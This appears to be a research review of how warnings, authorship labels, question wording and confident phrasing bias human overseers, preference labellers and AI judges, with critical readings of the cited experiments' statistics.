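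Vicente and Matute also conclude from the third experiment that the warning stopped people from repeating the AI's mistake once the AI was off. They reason that the unwarned group differed significantly from people who had never used the AI, whereas the warned group did not. But the error rate was 15% in the warned group, halfway between 24% in the unwarned group and 6% among people who had never used the AI. Neither 9-point difference was significant, so the data do not show whether the warning removed the effect of having used the AI, halved it or did nothing.

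The warning had no significant effect on the samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells. In the second experiment, warned people classified 59% of these samples the way the AI would have, compared with 66% for unwarned people (p = 0.28). In the first experiment, even the uninformed group's 54% was too close to chance to show that they had extended the AI's mistake to these samples, so there was little effect for the accuracy information to reduce. The third experiment shows the AI's influence more clearly, because people who had used it classified more of the equal samples its way than people who had worked alone. Many comparisons in preference labelling also have no clear right answer, so if an AI suggests labels, its preferences may continue to influence close comparisons after the suggestions stop.

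### A stronger warning with an order to ignore the AI

A more forceful message may work better. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, trained people without medical experience to find cancers in breast X-rays. On some images, a red box marked a suspicious area. Of the images that contained a cancer, 60% had the box around it, 20% had the box in the wrong place, and 20% had no box.

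In the first experiment, 20 people read that the boxes greatly help people find cancers. Another 20 read that the boxes were "likely to cause you to miss a cancer" if used incorrectly. The groups did equally well. In the second experiment, the positive message also asked people to use the boxes. The negative message said that the boxes were often incorrect and that people can rely on them and fail to search the image properly. It also said, "Please IGNORE the CAD cues and DO NOT use them" (CAD stands for computer-aided detection). When a box was in the wrong place, people who had read the negative message missed fewer cancers (p = 0.04) and raised fewer false alarms (p = 0.03). When the box was correct, they missed about as many cancers as the other group.

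A third experiment repeated the strong messages but put cancers in only 10% of the images, which is closer to the rate in real screening, though still far above it. The negative message again reduced false alarms but no longer reduced missed cancers.

One group was told to use the boxes and the other to ignore them, but no group received a neutral message. The difference may therefore come partly from the positive message increasing over-reliance. The negative message also combined a warning with an instruction, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

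People did not fully obey the order either. They still made more errors when a box was in the wrong place, perhaps because a bright red box draws the eye whether or not someone wants to use it. Any interface that displays an AI's verdict beside the item has this problem, since the overseer sees the verdict before judging the item independently. In an earlier study by Kunar, people missed fewer cancers when they examined the image before the boxes appeared than when the image and boxes appeared together.

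### Rejecting good advice along with bad

A warning that makes people ignore an AI will lead them to follow wrong advice less often, but it may also make them reject correct advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that common measures, such as how often people switch to the AI's answer, show how much people rely on the AI but not whether they should. People rely on an AI appropriately when they follow its advice if it is helpful and reject it if it is not.

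Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 questions, and the AI is right on 70 of them and the person on 30. If the person always follows the AI, they get 70 right. If a disclaimer makes them reject a random 30 of the AI's answers, they avoid about 9 mistakes but lose about 21 correct answers, and get about 58 right. In a study that counted only wrong advice, the disclaimer would appear to reduce over-reliance by 30%. To improve decisions here, the disclaimer would have to make people reject wrong advice at more than about 2.3 times (70/30) the rate at which they reject correct advice.

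Vicente and Matute's task could barely detect this drawback. People could see which colour was more common, so they had little reason to reject correct advice, and error rates on the other samples were low in every group. The task is a good test of whether people follow advice they could have checked, but not of what they do when they can't tell whether the AI is right.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured both kinds of mistake with harder questions. In their study, 400 crowd workers answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of beans in two jars. After each answer, they saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, which was sometimes wrong, and answered again. They could earn a bonus of up to 20% of their pay for accuracy.

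One group saw only the advice. A second also saw a disclaimer encouraging them to verify it. A third saw highlighting on words the model was uncertain about, and a fourth received guidance that did not state the answer directly. The interventions reduced over-reliance, but generally by making people rely less on all advice, including useful advice. Only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, and only on the logic questions.

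The difference may arise because people can check the argument in a logic question by rereading it, but can do little when told to verify a bean count. There were only two questions of each type, so the result could also depend on the particular questions. If the first explanation is right, disclaimers should help labellers more with errors they can find in the text, such as contradictions, than with obscure factual claims they cannot look up.

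Bo and colleagues also found that participants' confidence rose more after wrong decisions about whether to rely on the advice than after correct ones. A project therefore could not safely use a labeller's confidence to decide which AI-assisted judgements to check again.

Warnings can also be wrong about a particular system. Vicente and Matute cite a study by Gaba and colleagues in which people were less likely to trust a fair model after reading a warning that it might be biased. A standard disclaimer on every AI system would have this problem wherever the system is more accurate than its user. A more useful message might describe the cases in which a system tends to fail. None of Vicente and Matute's participants learned that the AI's errors were all on one kind of sample, although they would then have known where to check.

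### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act includes a requirement similar to a warning for systems it classes as high-risk. These include safety components of certain products, and some AI systems used in areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Under Article 14(4)(b), providers must enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely on a system's output. The Act's original timetable applied these rules to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

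Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. Automation bias is the only psychological bias named in the Act, although overseers are probably subject to others, such as framing effects. Article 14 applies to people who oversee a system in use, so it would not normally cover labellers whose judgements help to train one.

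There is a reasonable case for the requirement. People cannot deliberately correct for a bias they have never heard of, and telling them about it is easy. Kunar and Watson add that companies selling detection systems are likely to advertise the benefits and say little about the errors, so without a legal duty overseers might hear only about the benefits. Article 14 also requires that overseers can understand a system's strengths and limitations, interpret its output and override it.

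The main criticism is that knowing how often an AI is wrong does not guarantee better decisions. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, 85% of the warned group and 81% of the unwarned group later reported noticing errors in the AI's recommendations. Both groups estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true figure, yet they had followed its wrong advice about a third of the time.

These participants knew that the AI made errors, but Article 14 concerns overseers' awareness of their own tendency to over-rely on it. Because of the bias blind spot, people can know about the errors without seeing this tendency in themselves. Kunar and Watson's strong warning comes closest to testing the message that Article 14 calls for, because it described how people over-rely on the boxes. But it also ordered people to ignore the boxes, so none of this is direct evidence that awareness of automation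 bias works on its own.

Laux and Ruschemeier also object that the duty to enable awareness of automation bias falls on the system's provider, when it should fall on the organisation that deploys the system instead, or on both. Automation bias occurs where people use the system, and its causes include their motivation and their workplace as well as the system's design. The provider controls the design, but the deployer controls much of the rest. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence, but they have no specific duty about automation bias. A provider could therefore supply a clear warning to an agency whose staff have only a minute for each case and no time to act on it.

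Enforcement would also be difficult, because to show that an overseer relied too much on an AI, a regulator has to know what the right decision would have been. In an experiment, researchers can plant wrong advice on cases with known answers and compare overseers with people who work without the AI, as Vicente and Matute did. A hospital could do this with old scans whose diagnosis later became certain. But an asylum claim may never have an agreed answer, and Laux and Ruschemeier argue that for many oversight decisions it will be difficult or impossible to identify one. They suggest that technical standards, which will accompany the Act, should refer to the latest research on automation bias. They also question whether the law should regulate the risk of the bias itself instead of only requiring awareness of it.

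## Telling evaluators who wrote a text

People can use an AI's error rate to judge how far to trust it, and they often use an author's name in the same way. But a name also changes readers' impression of a text, so adding it can create a framing effect as well as correct one.

### Swapping the labels on two versions of a story

In 1947 the French writer Raymond Queneau published *Exercises in Style*, which tells the same dull anecdote, about a quarrel on a bus, in 99 styles. For *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) took 30 of these versions from the English translation, including a sonnet, a telegram and one in Cockney dialect. They had GPT-4 rewrite a plain version of the story in the same 30 styles. Readers then saw Queneau's version beside GPT-4's and chose the one that better matched the style.

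A blind group saw the texts marked only "A" and "B". A second group saw correct labels, "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4", and a third saw these labels swapped. The 556 readers, recruited through Prolific, each made five comparisons and earned $4.50 for about 17 minutes of work.

Readers chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels and 61.5% with swapped labels. Moving the human label from one text to the other therefore shifted choices by 13.7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is about 9 to 18 points, which is probably a little too narrow because it was calculated as if each person's five choices were independent.

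A labelling project would normally choose between showing evaluators correct authorship labels and showing none. Correct labels lowered the share of choices favouring GPT-4's versions by 7.5 points, enough to turn a small majority into a small minority. A reward model trained on the blind choices would score GPT-4's versions slightly above Queneau's, and one trained on the labelled choices would score them slightly below.

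Queneau's reputation, rather than a dislike of AI writing, may explain some of the shift, since the human label named an author and a translator. Readers also took about 90 seconds to decide with labels and 116 seconds without them, which suggests that they read less when they had labels to rely on.

One of the styles was the lipogram, which avoids a chosen letter, so readers could check whether a text followed the rule. The letter here was "e", and GPT-4's attempt used it nine times. People chose this text less often when it was labeled as human-written (6 of 33) than when it was labeled as AI-written (12 of 31). The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the human label helped a text that visibly broke the rule.

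### Why AI judges do not solve the problem

Haverals and Martin gave the same task to 13 language models, and the labels moved their choices two and a half times as far.

| Labels shown | People choosing GPT-4's version | AI judges choosing GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |
| Shift from correct to swapped | 13.7 points | 34.3 points |

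All 13 models favoured whichever text had the human label, each by more than the average person did. The researchers also tested the models with plainer labels ("AI-authored" and "Human-authored") and with labels that flattered the AI ("written by an award-winning AI"). The models' bias stayed about as large, so Queneau's fame does not explain it.

The models chose GPT-4's version in 9 of 39 trials when the labels were correct and in 35 of 39 when they were swapped. Their explanations changed too. Queneau's translator had spelled out the Cockney accent phonetically, while GPT-4 relied mostly on slang. One model that saw the correct labels praised the translator's "extensive phonetic representation", while another that saw the swapped labels called the translator's version "nearly incomprehensible".

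Haverals and Martin suggest that the models learn to favor human authors, first from critical writing about AI-made work in their training data and then from RLHF. They did not compare models before and after RLHF, so their experiment cannot show how much each stage contributes. In either case, AI judges may have the same prejudices as the people they replace.

A stated author can also change which question an AI judge answers. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, had four models write 4,800 statements on 24 social and political topics. Each model then rated how much it agreed with every statement ten times, once with no stated author and once with each of nine stated authors, such as "a person", "a person from China" or a named AI model.

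When no author was stated, average agreement was above 90%, regardless of which model judged the statements and which wrote them. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. The drop was largest in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, at 6.2 points overall and 24.4 points on international politics. It rated its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the author was given as "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its reason was that a Chinese person should hold Beijing's view, so it was apparently judging whether the statement suited its author instead of the statement itself.

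Germani and Spitale report that attributing the statements to an AI moved each model's average rating by less than 1 point from its blind rating. This is far smaller than the effect on literary style. But the models rated each statement alone, and most ratings were near the top of the scale. When an evaluator chooses between two texts of similar quality, even a small effect can decide the choice.

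The named author still affects the scores that newer AI judges give. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to score the writing in 90 AI-generated texts from 0 to 10, and changed only the filename. On average, all three scored a text 0.11 to 0.13 points lower when the filename named an AI than when it named a person. The effect on a particular text can be larger. In an earlier test on four documents Popov had written, naming a rival AI raised Sonnet's score for one document by 0.77 points and lowered its score for another by 0.11.

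Popov suggests averaging the scores of several models to remove some of this bias, but that works only if the models are biased in different directions. On the 90 texts, all three models gave lower scores to texts with AI names, by about the same amount, so their average would be about as biased.

### A true label that made judgements worse

People are sometimes at least as susceptible to authorship labels as AI judges are. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) paid 505 Americans to rate the logic of 32 news comments from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as defending a practice only because it is traditional. Each person saw either the same authorship label on every comment or no labels.

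| Label | Average rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| None | 2.40 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |

Sound comments received similar ratings under every label, so the AI label did not make people harsher than no label did. But the two labels that named a human first made people more lenient towards bad arguments. One of those labels, "human with AI assistance", was true of every comment in the study, so people who were told accurately how the comments were written were worse at spotting fallacies than people who were told nothing.

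Three AI judges gave similar ratings whatever the authorship label. But *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) cites an experiment in which both people and AI judges trusted identical content more when it was labeled as coming from a human. Whether people or AI judges are more susceptible seems to depend on the task and the model.

### Believing a label without discounting the message

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a message persuades people less when it is labelled as AI-generated, as it should if they trust AI authors less. Each of the 1,601 American participants read a message of about 100 words, written by GPT-4o, about one of four policies, such as paying salaries to college athletes. They were told that it came from "an expert AI model" or "a policy expert", or were not told its source.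 They rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

| Stated author | Average rise in support | Average rating of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Expert AI model | 9.44 | 63.5 |
| Policy expert | 10.73 | 64.8 |
| None | 9.35 | 63.9 |

None of these differences was significant. Compared with no label, the AI label changed persuasion by 0.1 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0). The label may therefore have reduced persuasion slightly, but probably by less than a fifth of the message's effect.

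Disbelief does not seem to explain this. Gallegos and colleagues report that 94.6% of the people who saw the AI label believed it. That figure includes anyone who had not wondered about the author before being asked, so active belief was probably less common. Removing the people who failed the belief check still left no effect of the AI label compared with no label.

People can believe that an AI wrote a message without doubting it for that reason. The message about college athletes said that college sports brought in $18.9 billion in 2019, and a reader who finds that figure convincing may not care who wrote the message. The accuracy ratings fit this explanation, because people rated the message about equally accurate whoever they were told had written it. The result may not hold for a plain "AI-generated" label on unchecked text, because the word "expert" may have reassured readers as much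 as "AI" worried them, and the researchers had already corrected the factual errors.

Labels have more effect when authorship bears directly on the claim. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) found that labels on posts with AI-generated images reduced belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations in two experiments. Learning that no camera took an image removes a reason to believe the event happened, while the quality of an argument for paying athletes doesn't depend on who wrote it.

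A label's effect also depends on how close the choice is. In Haverals and Martin's experiment, swapping the labels multiplied people's odds of choosing GPT-4's version by 1.75, which raised its share of choices from 48% to 62%. The same change in odds would raise a 90% share only to 94%. A label too weak to change anyone's mind about a policy could therefore still change the outcome of many close comparisons in preference labelling.

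### Deciding whether to hide the source

In a blind evaluation, evaluators are not told who or what produced the text. This removes one frame, but it also removes information that may help them judge the text's reliability. The designer therefore has to consider whether knowing the source would give evaluators relevant information that they cannot find in the text.

Knowing who wrote a poem usually would not help an evaluator judge its style. An evaluator asked which of two poems better imitates a telegram can see the clipped sentences and missing articles in the text. Readers unsure of their own taste might reasonably take a famous name as a hint that they have missed something, much as a speaker's choice of frame can leak information. But their answers would then reflect the poet's reputation, when the project wanted their own judgement. Knowing the author would be more useful for judging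 whether a poem is original, because a poem copied from an earlier author can look original to someone who has never seen the source.

The case for showing the source is stronger for medical claims. Suppose a reviewer has to judge claims about which drugs are safe to take together, without being able to check them. Half the claims come from pharmacists, who are right 95% of the time, and half from an old chatbot that is right 70% of the time. Whatever the source, the reviewer notices something suspicious in 60% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones.

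| What the reviewer knows about the source | Chance that a claim is true | Chance that it is true if it looks suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| A pharmacist | 95% | 76% |
| The chatbot | 70% | 28% |
| Nothing | 82.5% | 44% |

A reviewer who doesn't know the source should reject every suspicious claim, which means wrongly rejecting 76% of the suspicious claims from pharmacists. If told the source, the reviewer should accept the pharmacists' suspicious claims and reject the chatbot's.

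In this example, the useful information is how often each source is right, and "written by an AI" is a poor substitute for it. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes experiments in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments partly made up for this. Such a label could lead people to reject a true correction.

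Showing reviewers the source also causes a problem if their judgements will train a reward model, which normally receives only the request and the answer. If reviewers trust pharmacists more, the reward model can reproduce their decisions only through features of the text, so it may learn to reward answers that sound like a pharmacist wrote them. Checking the claim itself would avoid this, though it takes more work than adding a name.

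Removing the author's name does not make an evaluation completely blind, because evaluators can still guess who wrote the text. In a study by Gallegos and colleagues, 39% of the people who saw no label thought a human had written the message and 31% thought an AI had. AI judges can also favour a familiar style without any label. In Popov's test with neutral filenames, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon scored texts by their own developers' models 0.34 and 0.55 points higher than expected, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored its own family's texts 0.28 points lower.

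In a press release on idw, a German science news service, Germani and Spitale recommend asking an AI judge the same question with and without the source. If the answers differ, the source affected the judgment, but the difference doesn't show which answer is better. They also recommend scoring against fixed criteria, such as evidence and logic, to keep attention on the content. Fixed criteria may help less than they seem to. When Haverals and Martin's models discussed whether the texts followed a formal rule, swapping the labels changed which text they favoured on that point in 30% of cases, compared with 9% when they discussed clarity. However, the models wrote these explanations after choosing, and scoring each criterion before the overall choice might work better.

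A project could ask human evaluators to judge a text blind, then reveal its source and let them revise their judgement. It could keep both judgements and use the revised one for a medical claim and the blind one for a poem. None of these experiments tested that procedure, and people may be reluctant to change a judgement they have already given.

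## Changing what preference labellers are told and asked

The people who run a labelling project decide how much to tell labellers about a text's source, how to train them, and which question to ask. A few researchers have changed these things during preference labelling itself, though mostly with games and driving videos instead of written answers.

### A delivery game with known scores

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues asked people to compare short paths taken by a delivery van on a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points and hitting a sheep lost 50. An ordinary move took away 1 point, and driving over a coin added 1. Participants learned these rules and practised driving the van before comparing any paths.

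An algorithm that learns from such comparisons has to assume how people choose. The most common assumption, called partial return, is that people prefer the path that scored more points. Another, called regret, is that they prefer the path whose decisions were closer to the best available.

Suppose path A collects a coin and scores −2 over three moves, but heads away from the destination, so that the best finish from there adds 42 points. Path B scores −3, and the best finish from there adds 47. Partial return favours A, because −2 is more than −3. Regret favours B, because its best total is 44 and A's is 40. Both rules use the Bradley–Terry formula, with the score so far or the negative of the regret in place of the reward score. With b = 1, partial return predicts that 73% of people will choose A and regret predicts 2%, so an algorithm that assumes the wrong rule will misinterpret the labels.

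A third rule, change in expected return, differs from regret only when luck affects the result. Buying a lottery ticket that wins, for example, is a poor decision that leaves the buyer better off, so it scores badly under regret but well under change in expected return.

### Three ways to move the labels

The first intervention showed labellers each path's score or regret beside it, without telling them to use the number. The intervention is only a proof of concept, because people running a real project don't know the true reward.

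The second trained people to follow a rule. Those learning partial return calculated the "score so far" for three paths, saw a worked example and practised on 12 pairs with feedback. The researchers also warned them against other ways of choosing, such as picking the van that looked likely to score more later. In another version, people trained on the delivery game and then labelled paths in a spaceship game with different scores.

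The third changed only the question. The comparison group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Others answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", meant to encourage preferences based on partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?", meant to encourage preferences based on regret.

| Intervention | People per group | Target rule | Labels matching the rule, comparison group | Labels matching the rule, after the intervention |
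|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | 39–42 | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Showing the numbers | 42–43 | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | 10 | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| New question | 9 | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
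| New question | 9 | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Showing labellers the numbers and training them each moved labels towards either rule, regret or partial return, but in the new game only the partial-return training worked. The researchers suspect that calculating regret tired people out. Participants trained in regret had more difficulty focusing than those trained in partial return (2.4 against 1.2 on a seven-point scale). They also had less room to improve, because untrained people already tended to follow regret.

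Rewording the question moved labels about 10 points towards partial return but had no clear effect for regret. In a version of the game where tunnels sent the van to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage labelling by change in expected return. Labels moved significantly towards regret, but not significantly towards that rule. A question can therefore change labels in a way its designers did not intend.

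The sizes of these effects are uncertain. In the training and question experiments, nine or ten people produced each set of labels, but the significance tests treated every label as independent. Several published p-values also do not match the published percentages. The researchers excluded 19 of 49 people from the training experiment and 33 of 60 from the question experiment, mostly for poor understanding or inattention. In the training experiment, they excluded one of the 11 people who learned regret but nine of 19 in each of the other groups, so the remaining groups may not have been comparable.

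The experiment that showed labellers the numbers had more participants, but its groups judged different pairs of paths. Pairs in which one path ended early made up 46% of the partial-return group's labels and 41% of the regret group's, but only 21% of the comparison group's. If those pairs were easier to judge, they would account for some of the improvement.

### What the algorithm learned

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then trained reward functions on the labels and checked how well a van following them would perform. They counted driving as near-optimal if it closed at least 90% of the gap between random driving and the best possible driving. Showing people the numbers generally produced near-optimal driving more often, and so did the regret training. The partial-return training did not, even though it had moved the labels by more than 20 points.

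The partial return rule itself causes this failure. If the reward for every move rises by 10 points, two three-move paths both gain 30, so the rule predicts the same labels as before. But the van can now earn points by driving around forever, and the reward no longer favours finishing. Only pairs in which one path ends earlier can rule out such a reward, and the training experiment had few of the most useful ones. When the researchers added 50 artificial labels for such pairs, the learned rewards improved. Labels that fit the assumed rule are not enough if the labelled examples lack information needed to learn the reward.

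In the new game and in the question experiment, the regret interventions did not increase the share of labels that matched the rule, yet the learned rewards were better than the comparison group's. Better conformity to the rule is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement. The researchers compared these rewards by looking at graphs, without a significance test, and there were so few labellers that the improvement could be due to chance.

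### The same lever can distort labels

If an algorithm assumes that preferences reflect partial return, asking labellers about "immediate outcomes" could produce labels that fit that assumption better. The same question could make labels worse for an algorithm that assumes regret. The training experiment is some evidence of this, because people trained in partial return gave labels that fitted regret less well than those of untrained people.

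A company that wants to know which written reply is more accurate might instead ask labellers which one a customer would be happier to receive. The labels would look like any others, but the reward model would learn to favour replies that please customers. A change of wording can correct labels or distort them, depending on what the labels are for, so a project needs to decide their purpose before it chooses the question. It can't determine that purpose by checking whether the labels match an algorithm's assumptions.

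Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues claim to change how people express their preferences without changing the underlying reward function, meaning what people value. In the delivery game this is almost true by design, because the researchers told everyone how many points each thing was worth and excluded people who had not understood. Participants had little chance to bring their own values, and the researchers didn't measure those values before and after.

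A survey after the training partly tests this claim. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), people trained in partial return rated their agreement with the rule they were taught at 4.2, compared with 6.3 for people trained in regret. The partial-return group followed its rule about three-quarters of the time but agreed with it only moderately. This supports the claim, since they apparently followed the rule without being convinced of it. But it also means that some labels no longer recorded which path the labeller thought was better.

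The trained groups also answered a different question from the comparison group. The partial-return group was asked which path had "the highest score so far", a question with a correct answer. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of asking people to do arithmetic instead of stating a preference.

The claim is harder to defend for chatbot answers, where labellers aren't given a table of points. If people often form preferences while answering, as Ghafouri and colleagues argue, a new question may change their preferences as well as how they express them. The three rules also coincide when a labeller judges a single reply, which is how most language-model training works. The differences between them would matter more for long conversations and for AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks.

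### What labellers believe about the system

For tasks with many steps, the better choice can depend on which agent will carry it out. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The short road is better for a car that drives perfectly. For a car that sometimes swerves, a labeller should prefer the long road, even if the video of the short road shows a flawless drive.

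Their theory replaces regret for a perfect agent with regret for the agent the labeller imagines. The best belief for a labeller to hold is the one whose labels produce the best trained system. The theory also limits how much a mistaken belief can cost:

J(mistaken) ≥ J(best) − δ / (1 − γ)

J is the average total reward that the trained system earns, and δ is the size of the labeller's error about the value of one action. γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. At γ = 0.9, an error of 1 point can lower J by at most 10 points. The proof assumes that labellers apply their beliefs without random mistakes and that the system follows every label.

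The paper extends this limit to several errors by using the largest one as δ, but this seems too optimistic. A labeller who undervalues the better of two actions by 1 point and overvalues the worse by 1 point can choose an action that is almost 2 points worse, so the limit should be twice as large.

Dandekar and colleagues tested the theory with simulated labellers in a grid with cliffs. The agent sometimes moved at random, and the labellers' assumption about how often it did so could be right or wrong. The table gives the average reward after training.

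| Rate the labeller assumed | Agent's true rate: 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (a perfect agent) | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

When the agent moved at random 30% or 50% of the time, assuming it was perfect gave modestly worse results than the correct belief, by 0.37 and 1.09 points respectively, because the agent learned to walk close to the cliffs and often fell off. When the true rate was 10%, assuming perfection gave better results than the correct belief, by 1.64 points. Undue pessimism did more harm, lowering results by 4.43 points when a perfect agent was assumed to move at random 10% of the time. A project that warns labellers about a system's weaknesses could therefore make training worse if it exaggerates them.

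The human experiment used videos from a driving simulator. Before labelling, one group watched a car obey the traffic laws and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither. The first two groups also wrote down which skills the car should learn. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of legal drives, with one drive in each pair faster and the other more cautious. The researchers recruited 259 people and analysed 46 in each group, counting only answers given with extreme confidence.

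People who had seen the crash had a stronger preference for cautious driving than people who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015). Based on the published effect size, a random member of the crash group would give more cautious answers than a random member of the safe group about 66% of the time. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video, so it is unclear whether the crash, the safe drive or both changed the labels.

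The videos seem to have changed people's beliefs about the car, since an AI model rated the crash group's written comments as less favourable about its safety. Seeing a crash might also make people more cautious about driving in general. The experiment shows only that people's labels depend on what they have seen of a system. The researchers did not train a car on these labels, so nobody knows whether showing labellers either video would have led to a better car.

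A video like this is metainformation about the system being judged, and it can mislead labellers. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling labellers about the system's known limitations, or periodically showing them its current behaviour during training. They distinguish calibration, which uses a representative sample of that behaviour, from manipulation, which uses selected clips to push labels in a chosen direction. A single video of a crash is therefore calibration only if the car usually drives like that.

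A description can similarly affect how people rate a language model. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 paid participants work with one of six models on three tasks. An introductory page described the model accurately, oversold it as a stronger model, or undersold it as a weaker one. Before using the model, people rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 if it had been oversold and 4.79 if it had been undersold. The gap narrowed with use but did not close. The quality of the work depended on the actual model, not the description.

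Morabito and colleagues conclude that the preference data behind public leaderboards may measure expectations at least as much as performance. This conclusion goes beyond their experiment, in which people rated a whole system and never chose between two answers. Labellers who compare answers without model names would also not see the kind of description used in the experiment.

### Confident wording in rated answers

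Labellers see how an answer is worded even when the project hides everything else. In an early study of this problem, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowd workers marked the errors in the answers, and the researchers checked a sample themselves.

| Style the model was told to use | Answers in which crowd workers found factual errors | Answers in which the researchers found factual errors |
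|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers reported the fewest errors in assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The instruction changed the content as well as the tone, since cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. But this can't easily explain why workers missed so many of the errors in assertive answers. The researchers' percentages are imprecise, because they appear to come from only about 50 to 60 answers per style.

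The workers had clear instructions to check facts using Wikipedia or Google and to judge each kind of error separately where possible. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, so many may not have looked much up. Every worker who marked errors received these instructions, so the study can't show whether the instructions helped, but they plainly did not solve the problem. They also did not warn workers that a confident tone might mislead them.

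Hosking and colleagues also found that the order of questions matters. Some people marked specific errors before giving an overall score, while others gave only the score. In almost every case, the scores from people who had looked for errors were more closely related to the errors. Asking "Is anything here false?" first might therefore make labellers give more weight to accuracy. This is the same kind of influence as in the delivery game, because whoever writes the list of errors affects what counts as a good answer.

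Later work suggests that labellers still prefer confident answers, and that expertise weakens this preference. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that labellers favoured confident, verbose and well-formatted answers, as well as factually correct ones. One dataset had about 10,000 comparisons, each labelled by two experts, two non-experts and an AI. The experts favoured the measured traits less strongly than the non-experts did, and the AI favoured them most. These are correlations, and a confident answer may deserve its higher rating if it is also more accurate.

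Some surface cues hardly affect people. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) describes a test in which human raters saw answers with added markers, such as appeals to authority or popular opinion, but otherwise identical text. The raters' quality scores changed by less than 0.3 points, whereas the same kinds of marker lowered an AI judge's scores by 0.57 to 1.56 points. Warning labellers about such cues could therefore remove little bias.

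Telling evaluators more about the request can also reduce the influence of surface cues. Someone who asks for "a good exercise plan" may be a beginner or an athlete, and an evaluator who doesn't know which has little besides style to judge by. In *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024), evaluators who received such context justified their choices less often by style, tone or length and more often by content. The added context could also reverse the ranking of two models. Wu's choice-blindness experiment showed that written justifications are weak evidence of the real reasons for a choice, but the reversed rankings suggest that the choices changed too.

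### Warnings to labellers

No published experiment seems to have warned people labelling language-model outputs about framing, tone, length or confidence and compared their labels with those of unwarned people. Researchers who study these biases usually give only general instructions. For example, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a study of biases towards features such as length, jargon and flattery, asked paid raters to pay close attention to content and formatting and to justify their evaluations in detail. All the raters received these instructions, so there was no comparison group.

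The closest test comes from *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026). In two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed politics with an AI instructed to change their views. Some first read that language models "can sound confident and persuasive, but their responses aren't always accurate or balanced". They also read that models make honest mistakes, and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate by presenting one side of an issue.

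Orchinik and Rand report that warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). They converted each comparison to a percentage before averaging. On a 100-point scale, the average reduction was 2.1 points, while views in the unwarned groups moved by an average of 8.4 points, which would make the reduction about a quarter. The warnings clearly helped, but the size of the effect depends on how the results are combined. Telling people which way the AI would argue made no significant further difference.

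The warning did not significantly reduce trust in AI in general, which is encouraging for a labelling project that wants people to discount tone without rejecting every answer. However, the message combined the warning about tone with warnings about errors and motives, so the tone warning may have contributed little. Every AI in the study was also trying to persuade, so the experiments can't show whether warned people would be just as likely to discount balanced, accurate answers, which labellers often see.

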